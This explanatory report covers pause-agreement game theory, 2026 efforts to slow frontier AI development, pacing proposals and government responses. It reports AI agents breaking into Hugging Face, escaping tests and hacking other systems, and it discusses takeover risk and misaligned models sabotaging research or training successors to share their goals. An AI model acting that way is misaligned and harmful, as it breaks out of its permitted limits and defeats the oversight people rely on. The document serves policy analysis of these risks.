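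Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the harm from losing control seriously. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but it doesn't show whether any leader considers a catastrophe 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Their game also has only one round and leaves out secret cheating.

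### Agreements enforced by chips

Secret cheating is the main concern of Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what a chip had done or refuse to run forbidden work. In their game, an agreement is worth 1 to each country, while losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither country gains by cheating if

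**value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe in a race) × first cheater's chance of winning < 1.**

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable if the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, but raising the chance of catastrophe to a third brings it back to about 75%. Once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ (value of winning), a country never gains by cheating, however likely it is to win. This threshold is one in three when winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1 ÷ (value of winning), which does not follow from their own condition.

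Aarne and Petrie use the condition to compare two ways of using the chips. If the chips only report what they have done, a country that discovers cheating can immediately resume its own forbidden work, so the cheater gains little. If the chips refuse forbidden work, a country that secretly bypassed the restriction could get ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked. They therefore think reporting would probably make an agreement more stable. Its drawback is that if the agreement collapsed, every country could switch large numbers of chips to dangerous work at once.

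They acknowledge that countries would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, and that this makes cheating more tempting. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74% limit in their example would fall to 61%. The first cheater's chance of winning may also rise over time. If computing power grows during a pause, as in Gan's model, a secret project needs less time to get ahead, so an agreement that meets the condition when countries sign it may no longer meet it two years later.

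## The 2026 attempt to slow the leading companies

In formal models of pausing, each player knows what pace it has agreed to and decides whether to keep to it. In the second half of 2026, the frontier developers were still finding out whether anyone would agree to a pace. In July, employees asked for ways to slow down, and in September, rival chief executives said that development should slow. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

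### What the employees asked for

The US government had already held back some models that summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration spent about two months restricting new frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These restrictions limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training better ones.

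In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for some of its new capabilities.

Later that month, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The statement therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately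 pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. When there were 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Some signatories wanted to go further. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone and that survival depended on slowing the race together. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders were worried, but employees cannot commit their companies to anything.

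### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons for changing his view. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

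Amodei also writes in the essay that he saw little point in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models. Current models show many of the relevant failures, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

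The plan has three steps, each with different conditions:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This depends on the whole industry taking part, and some forms of it need government support because they are legally difficult.
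3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei compared that limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the potential for destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

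Several rivals responded within hours. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter. Altman made the most specific offer, saying that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators, which he called a "great idea". He welcomed federal safety standards too, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

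None of this committed a company to a slower pace. Evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but in September there was no such promise to check.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself. He agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in that position could benefit from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, but a weaker reason to reject limits altogether, since a leader also has sincere reasons to want them under the race model.

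### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project had already outlined what the limits in Amodei's second step might look like. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August about a week after the employees' statement, set out four options for the US government.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers and stop improving their models, including internal ones | They can stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run models |
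| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
| Older models only | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on assessed risk | Each company stays below a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each month | The assessors may be wrong, and companies or politicians may put pressure on them |

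The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, then move to either minimum shares or older models, and work towards the risk cap. It thinks the government could impose some form of pacing almost immediately.

Under the second option, a company would have only 5% of its computing power left to make its models more capable. It might try to pass off capability research as safety research, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart because many projects combine the two. The proposal therefore requires companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

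Requiring publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish. The group suggests starting with a 5% share, so that little is lost if companies misuse it, and raising the share once the rules work.

A rule that only older models may do AI research has the largest effect if takeoff is fast. If a new generation arrives every three months, a nine-month wait keeps the models used for research about three generations behind the newest one. If AI contributes little to research, the rule barely slows research, so people who doubt a fast takeoff have less reason to oppose it. The rule also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

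The risk cap comes closest to the real aim. The other rules slow a company down whether or not its work is dangerous, while a cap rewards it for withdrawing a suspicious model or choosing a safer design that needs more computing power. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk in advance, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

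The group gives an example in which a full-speed takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in AI takeover. It supposes that a risk cap could lower that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies.

As in Gan's model, a total risk of 40% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.51. Three companies at 1% a month add about 0.03 each month, so they use up the whole amount in

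0.51 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 17 months.

At full speed, the 75% risk corresponds to a hazard of 1.39 over 18 months, or about 2.6% a month for each company. The cap therefore cuts the monthly risk by about 60%.

But a monthly cap limits the total risk only if the takeoff has a fixed length. If the companies slowed down to stay under the cap, took 30 months, and each used its full allowance, the total risk would be about 59%. Keeping it at 40% would require a cap of about 0.57% a month. If a fourth company joined at 1% a month, the four together would reach 40% in less than 13 months. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so a real cap might vary over time, but regulators would still need to track the cumulative risk.

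Even a 1% risk per month is enormous by the standards of other industries. The group notes that the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It thinks AI companies might still find it extremely hard to keep the risk as low as 1% a month during an intelligence explosion.

The group prefers rules that slow the late stages of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and can also help most with safety research. But in Gan's two-country model, slowing the leader late increases the danger if a foreign rival keeps racing. A risk cap therefore makes more sense if other countries adopt one too.

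The AI Futures Project's members were confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about the Automated Coder milestone. Some saw a clear benefit in starting immediately, while others saw little or none. All wanted a moderate trial, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for published safety research, so that companies and auditors could learn how to run the system.

### China and investors

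The usual objection to a domestic slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei opposes a halt partly for this reason, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States has roughly a year before China would catch up, and could speed up again if necessary. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil or steal. Since American security is poor, racing ahead might give China more powerful AI soon afterwards. A country that slowed its AI research while improving its security could end up with a larger lead.

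This argument depends on American officials noticing in time that China is about to catch up. It is also more reassuring for the United States as a whole than for a single company, because American frontier developers are usually only a few months apart.

Investors were another source of pressure. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic went ahead with its share offering on 19 November. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from public shareholders, but it doesn't limit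 what the company trains.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint decision to train less powerful models could look like such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

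Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is compatible with Amodei's request. A company can invite evaluators or postpone its own training without consulting anyone, but it takes a legal risk if it negotiates a common pace with its rivals. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid this risk, because the companies would be following a rule instead of negotiating with each other.

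### The president's changing position

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two days after Amodei's essay (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 29 September, he brought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company to the White House, where they all signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

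According to Basu, the one-page accord asks for four layers of checks, including independent boards and outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu summarises its terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves, though it mentions possible future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord could spread the first of Amodei's three steps across the industry, but that step alone does not slow anyone down.

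On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Trump had become more willing to acknowledge the risks but had not backed a limit on the pace of development.

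### Did the companies slow down?

Companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI was rolling out GPT-5.6 in July and had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Chinese companies also released new models. Some of this work must have begun before September, so releases would reflect a change in pace only after a delay. But METR estimated that in October, a month after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress, the company's models were improving twice as fast as before.

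The first concrete restraint came on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh says Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Step | What Anthropic announced | Effect on the pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, the first stage of training, moves from November to January or later | Slows it, though work on existing models can continue |
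| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable | Slows it slightly |
| Staff | More than 100 technical employees move from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens who moved earlier | Probably slows it, by an unknown amount |
| Release pause | No general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve | No direct effect |
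| Security | Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and repairs to over 18,000 security flaws | No direct effect, but makes theft harder |

Anthropic's existing models stay available during the training delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can look for better algorithms in the meantime.

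The release pause could help prevent misuse and make it harder for rivals to distil new models. But if Anthropic keeps using stronger models internally, the gap between what the company has and what the public can see will grow. The AI Futures Project's rule on older models would have the opposite effect, since the public could get each new model before the company's own researchers used it.

The waiting period attracted the sharpest criticism. Amodei recommended that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the much shorter voluntary wait of 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models. Six waits of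 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

Häggström's estimate of 84 days is generous, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when people and older models can keep working. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its rivals do. Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended doing so in reply. They disagree partly about whether a company that stopped would persuade others to follow or lose its influence over them. Amodei relies on such influence, and says good practices at a leading company spread because rivals want to attract the same employees and customers.

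Outsiders may be able to check some of these steps. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm whether a large training run has started. The 14-day rule is harder to verify. Parekh reports that safety and security teams may use a new model during the wait, so an evaluator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project tried to avoid this problem by requiring publication. Because the steps are voluntary, an evaluator could report a violation but could not make Anthropic comply.

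Parekh reports an early rise of about 8% in Anthropic's shares, to $98.85, after the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a jump in the share price, at a time of growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Shareholders may have approved of the caution or decided that six weeks would make little difference. One day's trading cannot show how they would react to a much longer delay.

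### Bills in Congress

Amodei's second essay also proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh lists them, companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period and stop companies from training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety.

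This goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The draft did not require evaluators to have a licence, and it let the government block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

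Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed much stronger restrictions in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The narrower ban is closer to Amodei's waiting period, but legislators would have to decide how much AI help counts as self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum from models writing code to filter data, which companies have used for years, to models building their successors without human involvement.

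### Responses abroad

In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

The European Union already has binding powers. Since August, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the Commission's powers may not extend to the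 internal work that drives a takeoff.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Independent checks could provide some of the verification that a slowdown would need, but the compact would still have to add a limit for inspectors to verify. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham also indicated Britain should seek international principles before passing its own AI law,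 although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a British bill.
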